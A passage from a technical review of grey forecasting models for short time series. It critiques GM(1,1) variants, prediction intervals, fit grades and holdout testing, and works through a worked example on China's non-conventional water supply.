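*Improved GM(1,1) model based on Simpson formula and its applications* removes the same bias by replacing the trapezoid with Simpson's rule, which fits a curve through three neighbouring totals. Its discrete version also reproduces an exact exponential, but each equation spans two years, so five observations give three equations instead of four. DGM(1,1) achieves the same result with all four equations.

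Wanli Xie (2025), in *Grey system model on time scales*, combines the continuous and discrete models in a single equation, using a branch of mathematics that covers both continuous time and discrete steps. The running total grows by a factor of e^(−a) a year in the continuous case and 1 − a in the discrete case, so the two models can have different values of a but the same growth. Xie's only numerical test compares ways of accumulating the curve t², so it provides no evidence about forecasts.

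### Rolling windows

A rolling window drops the oldest value whenever a new one arrives, so that data from an earlier period don't distort the current trend. The forecaster has to choose the window's length, but with only five observations the options are four or five, and the data can't show which is better.

The choice of which years to fit matters more than any change to the weight, the starting value or the discretisation. Starting the water series in 2010 instead of 2011 brings the 2011 value into the regression and lowers the 2018 forecast by more than 7. A window of fixed length can also include a level shift, as the 2007–2011 window did.

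Li and colleagues try to automate the choice. Their model starts with seven values, and a statistical test of stability determines whether it adds an older value or drops the oldest. It also keeps a second version of the series, in which the model's forecast replaces the latest observation, and continues with whichever version predicted the next value better.

Li and colleagues report that their new model had an average error of 2.0% on GDP from 2015 to 2021, against 17.2% for plain GM(1,1). But they fitted the plain model once, to 2008–2014, and used it to forecast all seven years, while the new model received each year's actual figure before forecasting the next. A simple rolling window with the same updates had an error of 3.5%.

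An even simpler forecast adds the previous year's increase to the latest value. Its average error for 2015 to 2020, the years whose GDP figures the paper prints, is 2.0%, the same as the new model's.

Li and colleagues also chose their settings partly from the results. They used a length of seven because it gave the smallest forecast error, and they used different test settings for the GDP and heating data. The GDP version takes differences twice before testing, which reduces seven values to five. The test then has at most four equations for estimating at least three constants, which is too few to judge stability reliably.

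### Fractional accumulation

Ordinary accumulation gives every past value a weight of 1. In the fractional version that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2013, an order below 1 gives older values less weight. With an order of 0.5, the weights from the newest value backwards are 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on.

*The conformable fractional grey system model* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the calculation. For an order α between 0 and 1, the model divides the value for year k by k^(1−α) before adding the values up, and reverses the division at the end. The forecasts are therefore an exponential multiplied by k^(1−α), which lets percentage growth change over time.

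The order is a third constant, so five observations leave only one more equation than there are constants to estimate. On the water series, orders of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 all fit with an average error of at most 1.0%, yet their 2018 forecasts range from 93.7 down to 85.6. Order 1 fits best but gives the least accurate forecast.

Ma and colleagues choose the order by trying 201 values from 0 to 2 and keeping the one with the smallest fitting error. Their formula switches to accumulating twice as soon as the order exceeds 1, so an order of 1.01 isn't a small adjustment to an order of 1. They report that the fitting error often jumps near whole numbers.

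The newer model was tested on 21 series, using five values at a time to forecast up to three steps ahead. At three steps, its worst average error on any series was 19%, compared with 466% for the older fractional model. This is good evidence that the older model can produce very large errors when fitted to five values.

The comparison with an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past values, is much less convincing. In each of the first eleven series, the autoregression's three-step error is almost exactly two-thirds of its two-step error. Real forecasts wouldn't follow such a regular pattern, so the calculation probably contains a mistake.

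Researchers keep proposing new kinds of accumulation. *Generalized fractional grey system models* (2021) lists damping and exponential-kernel versions as well as the conformable one, and *The general conformable fractional grey system model and its applications* (2021) proposes another generalisation. The order of a new operator is no easier to estimate from five observations than the order of an existing one.

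### Added time terms

Another way to relax constant percentage growth is to add powers of time to the right-hand side of the equation:

dy/dt + ay = b + ct + dt²

With only the ct term, the yearly forecasts are an exponential plus a constant. Liu and Yang's method gives a curve of the same form by adding a constant to the data before fitting GM(1,1) and subtracting it from the forecasts.

The water series shows the drawback of each extra constant. The forecasts below come directly from the regression equation, not from solving the differential equation, so GM(1,1) gives 94.0 instead of 93.7.

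| Right-hand side | Constants, including a | Spare equations | Forecast for 2018 | Forecast if the 2015 value were 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | 2 | 94.0 | 95.7 |
| b + ct | 3 | 1 | 93.7 | 99.3 |
| b + ct + dt² | 4 | 0 | 85.9 | 88.2 |

Adding one time term leaves the fit and the forecast almost unchanged, but it makes the forecast about three times as sensitive to an error in the last observation. The standard error of *a* rises from 0.0036 to 0.090, so the data no longer show whether *a* is positive or negative.

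With two time terms, the equation fits all four values exactly, but it forecasts 2018 well only by luck. The constant a is now 3.13 instead of −0.125, and lowering the 2015 value by 3% would change it to −39, so a is too unstable to provide any information about the water supply.

### Correcting the residuals

Residual corrections keep the GM(1,1) trend and add a forecast of its errors, in case they follow a pattern. But five observations leave only four errors to base that forecast on.

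A Fourier correction fits repeating waves to the residuals of GM(1,1). Each wave needs a sine and a cosine coefficient, so one wave and a constant term add three parameters to the model's a and b. That makes five parameters, but a five-year series gives only four equations. The correction also repeats, so with a four-year wave the correction for 2016 is the same as for 2012.

A Markov correction sorts the errors into classes, such as high, middle and low, and estimates how likely an error in each class is to be followed by one in the same class or another. With three classes, there are six separate probabilities to estimate, since the three for each starting class must add up to 1, but four errors provide only three moves from which to estimate them.

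Some hybrids use all the data in a very short series before the correction begins. The discrete model in *A Hybrid Forecast of Exchange Rate based on Discrete Grey-Markov* (2012) has four coefficients, so five observations leave no spare equation even before the Markov and neural-network parts are fitted.

Neural networks can capture more complicated patterns, but they add many more weights. The small network that Wei and Xie fitted to the water series had thirteen. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Grey-informed neural network for time-series forecasting*, try to make this practical for small samples by training the network on two errors at once:

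total error = network error + ξ × grey-model error

The second term is meant to pull the network towards the grey equation. The modeller also has to choose its weighting ξ, between 0 and 1. The term may restrain an erratic network, but it adds no new information about the series, because the grey model's constants come from the same few observations. If the pull is strong, the forecasts will resemble those of GM(1,1), which a spreadsheet can produce.

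Xie and colleagues also propose a fractional version with another parameter, β. This version multiplies every accumulated value by the same number, then divides by that number in the final step. If the starting value is scaled in the same way, β cancels out and the forecasts match those from Ma and colleagues' method.

### Explanatory variables

GM(1,1) can't use known causes of growth, such as investment in desalination. GM(1,N) adds them. The second number in the name counts the variables, so GM(1,3) has the forecast series and two explanatory ones. Writing u₂ to u_N for the running totals of the explanatory series, the model is

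dy/dt + ay = b₂u₂ + … + b_N u_N

It has N constants. With five observations, one explanatory series leaves two spare equations and three leave none.

A more basic fault is that the standard solution treats the right-hand side as constant, although it depends on a running total that normally rises every year. Tien objected to this in 2012. Suppose a = 0.5, y starts at zero, and the right-hand side is simply t, because the explanatory series contributes one unit a year. After two years the correct total is 1.47, but the standard formula gives 2.53, 72% too high. The error arises even if a and b are known exactly.

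The original model also lacks the constant b of GM(1,1). Wei and Xie call it an incomplete extension for that reason, and credit Tien with adding the constant. The corrected model has one more parameter to estimate, so with five observations and one explanatory series, there is one more equation than there are parameters.

Even a correct solution needs future values of the explanatory variables. Wei and Xie point out that the forecaster may have to forecast those too, which adds another source of error. GM(1,N) is most useful when the future values are already known, as with a published construction plan. With five observations, it is usually simpler to forecast the existing supply and add the planned output of new plants by hand. The engineers who designed the plants can estimate that output at least as reliably as any regression on five values.

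### Many names for a few equations

Wei and Xie show that most of the linear models are special cases of one equation:

dy/dt = Ay + Bu(t) + c

Here A corresponds to −a in the usual notation, and u(t) is whatever the modeller adds. The choice of u gives the main families:

- Powers of time give the polynomial models. Depending on which powers they include, these have names such as NGM(1,1,k), NGM(1,1,k,c) and GPM(1,1,N).
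- Sines and cosines give the Fourier models, which cover GM(1,1) with Fourier-corrected residuals.
- Other data series give the multivariable models.

If y is a list of several series, the same equation forecasts them together. This framework does not cover the grey Verhulst and Bernoulli models, because they are non-linear.

Rewriting the equation in terms of the yearly values also removes the constant c, so models that look different can give nearly the same forecasts. In Wei and Xie's test on the water data from 2004 to 2015, a grey polynomial model with t and t² terms forecast 86.72 for 2018. The corresponding model of the yearly values, with only a t term and a constant, forecast 86.81. The difference came entirely from the estimated starting value.

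When a paper announces a new grey model, a reader can check what function of time its yearly forecasts follow and how many constants that function contains. If the function is an exponential plus a constant, the model belongs to a known family, even if the paper gives it a new name.

### How a search produces a close fit

Suppose twenty variants each forecast one holdout year, with independent errors that are typically 5%. Each variant has about a 16% chance of coming within 1% of the actual value, but the chance that at least one of them does is 97%. Real variants make similar errors because they use the same data, so the effect is smaller, but the best of many variants will still look more accurate than it is.

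In the water series, for example, a researcher who tried several fractional orders and looked at the results for 2016 to 2018 could report the order of 0.8, which has a holdout MAPE of 1.6% against 4.5% for plain GM(1,1). Nothing in the data up to 2015 favoured that order, and its fit was worse.

Wei and Xie's own choice has a milder form of this problem. They fitted five models of increasing complexity to the twelve years up to 2015.

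| Constants in the model | MAPE of fit | Holdout MAPE, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 8.7% |

The four-constant model was chosen partly for its low error on the three holdout years, and the same years were then used to compare it with other forecasting methods. The 1.3% is therefore too low an estimate of its error on new data. The neighbouring three-constant model had nearly four times the error, which suggests how much an error measured over three years can vary by chance.

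An optimiser makes such a search faster but harder for readers to see, because a paper may report one model with a tuned weight and fractional order when the program tried thousands. Naji (2026), in *A Critical Analytical Review of Hybrid Grey Models and Their Applications*, warns that many of these optimisers can stop at a poor solution and give different results from one run to the next. A forecaster can at least check for this by running the program several times. If the fits are equally good but the forecasts differ, the data haven't determined the constants.

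Naji also complains that hybrids need more data to avoid overfitting, which defeats the purpose of a method for small samples. Researchers often combine the parts without a theory of what each part should do, and they use different data sets, error measures and test periods, with few common benchmarks. Naji nevertheless concludes that hybrids perform significantly better than traditional grey models, but that conclusion rests largely on studies in which researchers chose their own data and comparison models.

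### A default for practitioners

For a series of five or so yearly values, DGM(1,1) is a sensible default among the grey models. It has only two constants, needs no tuning and reproduces a purely exponential series exactly. Plain GM(1,1) is just as good when growth is below about 30% a year. Exponential regression gives almost the same forecasts and runs in standard software.

Choosing which years to fit deserves more thought than choosing the formula. The window should start after the last known change in definitions or conditions, and the forecaster should fix it before looking at any holdout results. Refitting with one more year and one fewer, where the data allow, shows how much the forecast depends on the window. For the water supply in 2018, this gives a range of 86 to 94, which is more informative than the single forecast of 93.7.

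A third constant needs a reason from outside the series, such as a known ceiling or a published construction plan. If the only reason is a better fit, the forecaster should leave it out until there are enough later observations to test it.

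## How much four or five observations can support

Grey modellers often say that GM(1,1) needs only four observations. This is true of the calculation, which works with four values unless the fitted slope is exactly zero. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the series, and four values give almost no information about the likely size of the error.

### The case for four values

According to Ma and colleagues, Deng showed in an early report that four points are enough to build GM(1,1) and make acceptable predictions. Supporters also argue that a short series can be better than a long one. *Grey Differential Equation Modeling on Stock Prices* (Xue, 2005), a master's dissertation at the University of Cape Town, gives the example of a trader who has five daily prices for a share and wants to predict Monday's. Xue expects last week's prices to be more useful than those from two years ago,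 because the economy or the company may have changed since then. Xue adds that grey models make no assumption about how the data are distributed.

Deng assigned large samples to probability and statistics and small ones to grey system theory. Cui, who quotes him, disagrees and lists several statistical methods for small samples, including Bayesian inference (which combines the data with prior knowledge) and the bootstrap (which resamples the data). The oldest such tool is Student's t distribution, which William Gosset of the Guinness brewery published in 1908 because he had to draw conclusions from a few measurements.

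A related argument is that rival methods need far more data. *Application of a new information priority accumulated grey model with time power* (2019) says ARIMA did poorly in its tests because ARIMA needs more than 50 observations. That is reasonable advice for choosing among many ARIMA models, but the simplest one, which gives the drift forecast, can be calculated by hand from two values. Any method with two constants, such as a straight line or exponential regression, can run on four observations.

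### When a forecast from four values can be good

Suppose a series grows by a constant percentage, apart from an independent random error of typical size σ in each yearly value. GM(1,1) has four usable values in a series of five, because the first has no influence on the forecast. An exponential fitted to those four values misses next year's value by about 1.6σ. One fitted to the three usable values in a series of four misses by about 1.8σ.

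The naive forecast avoids the error in the estimated growth rate but misses the growth. One year ahead, the fitted curve has a lower average squared error if yearly growth exceeds about 0.7σ with four usable values, or 1.15σ with three. With 5% errors, those thresholds are 3.5% and 5.8% a year. The water supply grew by about 13% a year with much smaller errors, so four or five values were enough for a useful forecast. For a series growing by 2% a year with 5% errors, the planner would do better to repeat the last value.

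These figures also support part of the argument for dropping old data. Going from four usable values to three raises the typical forecast error by only 15%, a small increase to accept for removing a year that belongs to a different situation. When the planner kept the years before the 2011 jump in the window, the next forecast was 11% too high.

Tests of window length have produced different results in different fields. Comert and colleagues report that windows of four readings worked very well on traffic data. Xue cites Yan, Chen and Wang (2005), who tried 4, 6, 8 and 16 values for a noise filter and found that 16 fitted best. Such results come from long records, where a researcher can test a four-value window hundreds of times and measure its errors. A planner with only four yearly figures can use the same formula but has no further data to test it on.

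### Spare equations and the t distribution

Four observations leave GM(1,1) with one spare equation, or degree of freedom, and five leave it with two. Only these spare equations provide information about σ, because fitting the constants absorbs the rest of the error.

The estimate of σ is very rough when there are few spare equations. With two, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, and with one it could be more than thirty times the estimate. The t distribution allows for this by widening the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability.

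For exponential regression on m yearly values, the 95% prediction interval h years ahead, measured in logarithms, extends on each side of the forecast by

t × s × √(1 + 1/m + [h + (m − 1)/2]² / S), where S = m(m² − 1)/12

Here s is the estimate of σ from the fitting errors, and t comes from a standard t table with m − 2 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root allows for the random error in the future value, and the other two terms allow for errors in the fitted level and growth rate. The next table shows the interval one year ahead when s is 2%.

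| Observations in the series | Usable values | Spare equations | t | 95% interval around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12.71 | −37% to +59% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.30 | −13% to +15% |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 3.18 | −9% to +10% |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 2.36 | −6% to +6% |
| 20 | 19 | 17 | 2.11 | −5% to +5% |

The fifth observation makes by far the largest difference. With only four, the typical forecast error is just 15% larger, but the forecast interval is more than three times as wide. So a forecast from four values may well be good, but its user has almost no way to tell whether it is.

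### Intervals for the water supply

Exponential regression can substitute for GM(1,1) here because the two gave almost the same forecasts for the water series. The ordinary formulas also suit exponential regression better, since its regressor is the year, which contains no error.

| Series given to GM(1,1) | Values used | s | Forecast for 2016 | 95% interval for 2016 | 95% interval for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
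| 2011–2015 | 2012–2015 | 0.8% | 73.2 | 69 to 77 | 86.6 to 102 |
| 2012–2015 | 2013–2015 | 1.0% | 73.6 | 58 to 93 | 64 to 141 |
| Actual supply | | | | 70.85 | 86.40 |

The two forecasts for 2016 are almost identical, but losing one observation makes the interval more than four times as wide. With the minimum four observations, the interval runs from 58, a 10% fall from 2015, to 93, a 44% rise, so a planner couldn't have ruled out either.

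The narrower interval looks much more useful, but it depends on leaving out 2011. Exponential regression on all five values gives an s of 4.9%, six times as large as without 2011, because supply barely changed between 2011 and 2012. The forecast for 2016 is then 69.4, with an interval from 55 to 87. If 2011 was a normal year, the interval from 69 to 77 is much too narrow.

The actual supply in 2018 was 86.40, just below the 95% interval's lower limit of 86.6. One narrow miss proves little, since a 95% interval should miss one time in twenty. But a low result is what one would expect if growth was slowing, and the formula assumes it wasn't.

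The stated 95% holds only if growth is exactly exponential and remains so, and if the percentage errors are independent, normally distributed and have the same spread every year. Four values are too few to check these assumptions. The regression fitted to 2007–2010 gives an interval of 32.3 to 41.2 for 2011, but the trend changed and the actual supply jumped to 44.80. A prediction interval covers only random scatter around an unchanging curve, so the planner has to allow separately for new plants and changes of definition.

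### Cui's remedy for ignored statistics

Cui complains that grey modellers ignore the precision of their coefficients, but the thesis does the same with the textbook series 2.874, 3.278, 3.337, 3.390 and 3.679. GM(1,1) fits this series with an average error of 1.6%, and Cui then forecasts later values. Exponential regression on the last four values gives growth of 3.7% a year, with a 95% interval from −1.2% to +8.8%, so we can't be confident that the quantity is growing at all, even though the model fits the series closely.

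Cui's remedy is to require "statistical-grey consistency", which means that the grey model has to fit well and the regression behind it has to be statistically significant, usually with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the true slope were zero.) If the regression is not significant, the modeller changes the right-hand side of the differential equation, for example by adding an exponential, a polynomial or a sine and cosine, and tries again.

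A t-test can be run on four or five observations, because it needs only one more equation than unknowns, but only a very strong trend will be significant. Cui is therefore too pessimistic in thinking that the only available check is R², the share of the variation that the regression line explains. R² is a weak check on so few points, because four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have an R² above 0.9 about one time in twenty. The textbook series has an R² of 0.84, which sounds high but isn't significant.

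The thesis's main example of inconsistency is a series of 13 figures for disease in rape crops in Yunmeng County, Hubei. They rise from 6 to 45 and then fall to 15, a shape that no exponential can follow. The average fitting error is 30%, yet the fitted curve explains 98.7% of the variation in the running totals. Cui reports an R² of 45.4% for the regression itself, but this counts the first observation as a perfect fit. Without that observation, R² is 31.9% and the slope has a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

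To improve the fit, Cui converts the fitted totals back to individual values by a new rule:

fitted value = observed value × fitted total / observed total

The rule cuts the average error from 30% to 11%, but only because its formula includes the observed value. It can't produce a forecast, because a future year has no observed value yet.

Cui's basic requirement is sound, and a grey modeller with a dozen values could follow it. With five values, the two spare equations leave little room for extra constants, and trying several equations until one passes makes the p-value too low. With so few values, as with a nearly flat series, the last value or the average is a safer forecast.

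### Wei and Xie's simulation

A simulation can show how much estimates vary from sample to sample, because the researcher knows the true constants. Wei and Xie used two quantities that affect each other's growth:

dx₁/dt = −0.25x₁ + 0.70x₂

dx₂/dt = 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂

They sampled both curves over the same period at 21, 51 or 101 points, added one of three levels of random noise, and estimated the constants. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the nine combinations.

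| Estimates of the constant −0.25 in the first equation | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 points, highest noise | −0.249 | 0.606 |
| 101 points, highest noise | −0.236 | 0.224 |
| 21 points, lowest noise | −0.250 | 0.151 |

With 21 points and the highest noise, the average estimate over 1,000 samples was almost exactly right, but a typical single estimate was off by more than twice the constant's size. If the estimates were roughly normally distributed, about a third of them had the wrong sign. A forecaster has only one sample, so the accurate average doesn't make their estimate reliable.

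The forecasts were much better than these estimates suggest. The median error for integral matching in the same setting was about 6.5% ten steps ahead. The two quantities grow almost in proportion to each other, so an error in one constant can largely cancel an error in another. An analyst might therefore get a reasonable forecast from this model and still be completely wrong about how the two quantities interact.

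The size of the noise is uncertain because the standard deviations halve from one level to the next, while the paper's formula implies that the noise should fall by about 15%. The comparisons between sample sizes are still informative because they use the same noise setting.

The smallest sample had 21 points, about four or five times as many as grey modellers say they need. Each equation in the grey version has three constants, so four observations would give only just enough equations to solve for them. Wei and Xie cite papers from 2009 and 2013 on sample size in grey models but leave the variance of their own estimators to future research.

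### Grey ranges and what they mean

Grey theory has its own kind of interval, the grey number, which Xue describes as a range into which a number could fall. It has no probability attached. Wei and Xie also list grey models for series made up of intervals, such as the lowest and highest readings for each period. Those models forecast the future range of readings, which is different from the range of likely forecast errors. A reader who sees an interval in a grey paper should check which kind it is before treating it as a 95% range.

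Xue tested whether ranges calculated from a fitted GM(1,1) model contain the actual outcome, using daily prices of ten shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange over eight weeks in 2004. Xue fitted a model to each share's five prices for each week and forecast the following Monday's price, which gave 80 forecasts. Xue combined the estimated errors in a and b into a standard error for each forecast, which set the width of its range.

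| Range on each side of the forecast | Share of the 80 outcomes inside |
|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 35% |
| 2 standard errors | 57.5% |
| 4 standard errors | 87.5% |
| 8 standard errors | 95% |

With plenty of data, one standard error should cover about 68% of outcomes, and two should cover 95%. With only two spare equations, one standard error covers 58% even when every assumption holds, and covering 95% takes 4.3 standard errors. Xue's ranges did worse, partly because the formula leaves out the random movement of Monday's price. Share prices also wander from day to day, so their errors around a curve aren't independent.

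Some of the ranges were far too narrow. In one week, the share prices of the insurer Discovery lay almost exactly on an exponential curve, so the standard error was only 0.013% of the forecast. The forecast missed by 0.39%, which is small for a share price but thirty times the standard error, and so practically impossible by this calculation.

Grey modellers more often judge reliability by grading how well the model fits the data. The usual scheme compares the spread of the fitting errors with the spread of the data and counts how many errors are small. In Xue's test, better grades were associated with worse forecasts.

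| Grade of fit | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1.61% |
| 2 | 1.30% |
| 3 | 1.27% |
| 4 (unacceptable) | 0.93% |

This is probably because a strong trend spreads the prices out, so the fitting errors are small by comparison and the fit gets a good grade. In a nearly flat week, the fit gets a poor grade even though the prices are easy to forecast. Xue found that the forecast error was more closely related to the size of the parameter a than to the average fitting error, though neither relation was strong.

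Fitting errors would understate forecast errors even if the model were correct. For an exponential fitted to four values, the typical error one year ahead is about 2.3 times the typical fitting error. Counting the first value as a perfect fit raises the ratio to 2.9. In a larger test on monthly prices, with 297 models each fitted to five values, Xue found an average fitting error of 2.7% and an average forecast error of 9.6%, 3.5 times as large.

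Xue's most useful step was to express each standard error as a percentage of its forecast and use the average over all 80 forecasts. That average was 0.8%, which Xue multiplied by five for a 90% range (±4.0%) and by eight for a 95% range (±6.4%). The first range contains 77 of the 80 outcomes, and the second contains all of them. This is partly circular, because Xue chose the multipliers using the same 80 outcomes. But pooling removes the absurdly narrow ranges, since one lucky fit has little effect on the average.

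The water planner could do something similar with provincial supply figures. Fitting the same model to five years of data from each province and forecasting the sixth would give a few dozen forecast errors, a much better basis for a range than two spare equations. The planner would still need judgement to apply these errors to the national total, because they would be larger for small provinces than for the whole country, and a national change of definition would affect all of them at once.

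## Testing a fitted model before trusting its forecasts

Most papers on grey models grade a model before forecasting from it, nearly always on the same years used to fit it.

### The customary grades

The simplest check is the average relative error, which is another name for the MAPE of the fit. *Water Pollution Prediction in the Three Gorges Reservoir Area* treats a smaller average as a sign of more accurate predictions and leaves the acceptable limit to the analyst. *Analyzing maternal mortality rate in rural China by Grey-Markov model* sets a target of less than 5% but counts anything below 20% as acceptable.

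Two other checks compare the errors with the spread of the data. Write e(k) for the fitting error in year k, ē for the average error, S₁ for the standard deviation of the data and S₂ for the standard deviation of the errors. Then

C = S₂ / S₁

P = share of years in which |e(k) − ē| < 0.6745 × S₁

C is the posterior error ratio and P is the small error probability. The constant comes from the normal distribution, where half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean. *Calculation and realization of new method grey residual error correction model* gives the usual grades:

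| Grade | C | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | up to 0.35 | 0.95 or more |
| 2 (qualified) | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 3 (barely) | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 4 (unqualified) | above 0.65 | below 0.70 |

When C and P give different grades, *The Research of Improved Grey GM (1, 1) Model* takes the worse one.

The cut-offs appear to be a convention of the grey literature. The two columns are nearly the same test, because if the errors are normally distributed, a C of 0.35, 0.50 or 0.65 implies a P of 0.95, 0.82 or 0.70. When the errors average zero, C² = 1 − R², so the top grade only requires the curve to explain 88% of the variation.

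A model fitted to almost any series with a strong trend will have a low C, the ratio of the residuals' standard deviation to the data's. Wei and Xie fitted a straight line to the water supply from 2004 to 2015 with an R² of 0.955, equivalent to a C of 0.21. The line's forecasts for the next three years were off by 14.7% on average.

P is also very coarse on short series. With five observations it can only be a multiple of 0.2, so grade 3 is impossible. Some papers also contain misprints. *Analyzing maternal mortality rate* prints 0.6475 instead of 0.6745, and *Calculation and realization* states in its text that a smaller P means a more accurate model, which contradicts its own table.

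A forecaster can calculate C on held-out years, but authors normally calculate it on the fitted years and then draw conclusions about forecasts. *Spatio-temporal evolution and trend prediction of urban ecosystem service value*, for example, uses C and P to verify the accuracy of its GM(1,1) predictions of GDP and urban population. Software can encourage this habit. The R package that Ray, Kumar and colleagues describe in *Fitting and Forecasting of Grey Model* reports four error measures, all for the fitted values. To test its forecasts, the user has to run it on a shortened series and compare the forecasts with the omitted years by hand.

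### A 2% error with nothing held out

Lu and Chiu (2012), in *The Grey Forecasting Model on the Forecast of Green GDP Accounting*, report an error of 2.05% for their model of Taiwan's green GDP and conclude that it has "a high prediction validity". Green GDP is GDP minus the estimated cost of pollution and of using up natural resources. Their data are yearly figures from 2002 to 2010.

The 2.05% is a fitting error because it was calculated on the same nine years used to estimate the model. The paper reports no test on held-out years and no forecast for 2011.

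One study adds a residual correction to GM(1,1). It reports an error of 3.25% for the plain model, worse than the 2.71% of the drift model used for comparison, but it lists the plain model's fitted values a year late. Recalculating from the data reproduces the study's constants, but the 109.50 listed for 2004 (in units of 100 billion Taiwan dollars) is the model's value for 2003, and every later value has the same shift. With the values matched to the right years, plain GM(1,1) has an average error of 2.1%. Over 2004 to 2010, the only years the corrected model covers, the plain model's error is 1.9%, slightly better than the corrected model's, so the residual correction mostly made up for the indexing mistake.

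In a holdout test, GM(1,1) fitted to 2002–2007 follows those years to within 0.5% on average but misses 2008–2010 by 9.3%. Drift misses by 7.9%, and the naive forecast, which repeats the 2007 value, misses by only 3.7%. A fitting error of 0.5% or 2% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy over the next three years. The test doesn't show that GM(1,1) is generally worse than the naive forecast, because green GDP fell in 2008 and 2009, during the world financial crisis, and no curve fitted to the earlier years could have predicted that.

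### Holding out years from several origins

Statisticians recommend rolling-origin evaluation. The forecaster first fixes the model, the length of the window and any other settings, then fits the model to the data up to some early year and forecasts the next few years. The model's forecasts are compared with naive and drift forecasts made from the same data, which they should beat. The forecaster then moves the origin forward by a year, refits and forecasts again, and continues until the data run out. The forecaster should report the error separately for each horizon (one year ahead, two years ahead and so on).

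The settings have to come first, or the holdout becomes fitting data, and every method must receive the same information.

Five observations allow only one such test, because removing one leaves the minimum of four. GM(1,1) fitted to the water supply from 2011 to 2014 forecasts 64.9 for 2015, an error of 0.7%. That is encouraging, but it is a single forecast one year ahead, and the errors for 2016 to 2018 averaged 4.5%.

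### The water series from eight origins

The water supply figures go back to 2004, so we can repeat the five-year fit from every forecast origin between 2008 and 2015 and score each fit on the following three years. The exponential regression here uses all five values in the window, whereas GM(1,1) in effect uses only the last four.

| Last year used | C of GM(1,1) | GM(1,1) | Drift | Naive | Exponential regression |
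|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.12 | 6.6% | 7.4% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| 2009 | 0.08 | 7.5% | 12.0% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| 2010 | 0.09 | 15.0% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 11.6% |
| 2011 | 0.31 | 14.7% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 5.2% |
| 2012 | 0.34 | 6.1% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 3.4% |
| 2013 | 0.33 | 1.1% | 7.5% | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| 2014 | 0.20 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 0.04 | 4.5% | 6.2% | 18.3% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 7.7% | 8.7% | 20.2% | 5.7% |

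All eight GM(1,1) models get the top grade, since C never exceeds 0.35 and P is always 1, but their forecast errors range from 1.1% to 15.0%. The 2013 model had one of the worst fits but made the most accurate forecasts, while the 2010 model had one of the best fits and made the least accurate ones.

How the methods rank depends on where the 2011 jump falls in the fitting window. In the 2007–2011 window it is the last value, which inflates the growth rate that GM(1,1) compounds. Drift also starts from the high 2011 figure, so both methods have an error of 11% in 2012. But drift adds the same 4.8 units each year, and by 2014 it is only 3% too high, while GM(1,1) is 17% too high. Even the naive forecast beats GM(1,1) from this origin, because supply hardly changed in 2012.

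In the 2011–2015 window, the jump comes before the four values that GM(1,1) fits, so it doesn't distort the growth rate. Drift does worse here because its line starts in 2011 and includes the flat year that followed, which makes its yearly step too small.

The treatment of the first year can also change a model's grade. From the 2011 origin, counting the first year as a perfect fit lowers the average fitting error of GM(1,1) from 5.6% to 4.5%, which passes the 5% rule.

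An author could correctly report an error of 1.1% after testing only the 2013 origin, or that GM(1,1) is nearly twice as inaccurate as drift after testing only 2011. Testing eight origins is better than testing one, but the results are far from independent because the windows overlap, the 24 forecasts from each method cover only ten different years, and the 2011 jump affects most of them. GM(1,1) beats drift from six of the eight origins, but a fair coin gives six or more heads in eight tosses about one time in seven.

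| Years ahead | GM(1,1) | Drift | Naive | Exponential regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 5.6% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 5.3% |

Drift is slightly better than GM(1,1) one year ahead but worse after that, which the three-year average doesn't show. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so the fall from 6.9% to 5.3% in the last column is probably chance. It gives an idea of how noisy an average of eight values still is.

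Exponential regression has the best record here, probably because it uses the extra observation. In its forecast from 2011, for example, the low 2007 figure helped hold its growth estimate down to 13.4% a year.

At the start of 2016, a planner with the full record could have scored only the forecasts made from origins between 2008 and 2012, where GM(1,1) had an average error of 10%. That was higher than the 4.5% error that followed, but it would have been a far more useful guide than the fitting error of 0.5%.

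### The 2015 forecast ten years later

The official figures now reach 2025. China supplied 25.66 billion cubic metres of water from "non-conventional sources" that year, 0.5 billion more than in 2024, according to *去年我国万元国内生产总值用水量同比下降4.5%* (魏, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report on the water ministry's annual bulletin. In the units of the water series, this is 256.6 for 2025 and 251.6 for 2024.

| Forecast made from 2011–2015 | 2024 | Error | 2025 | Error |
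|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 251.6 | | 256.6 | |
| GM(1,1) | 197.9 | −21% | 224.2 | −13% |
| Exponential regression | 152.4 | −39% | 168.1 | −34% |
| Drift | 108.8 | −57% | 113.8 | −56% |
| Naive | 64.5 | −74% | 64.5 | −75% |

A three-year holdout could not have settled which curve to use for ten years. GM(1,1)'s forecasts were too high from 2016 to 2018, so anyone checking them then would have concluded that the model overstated growth. By 2024 they were far too low. Wei and Xie also concluded that their own exponential overstated growth, and preferred a model with slower growth. Extended to 2025, their preferred model gives 153 and the exponential gives 201.

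GM(1,1) comes closest in the table, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Its error shrank between 2024 and 2025 only because the official figure rose by 2% while the model's forecast rose by 13.3%. If both continued at those rates, the forecast would overtake the official figure in 2027.

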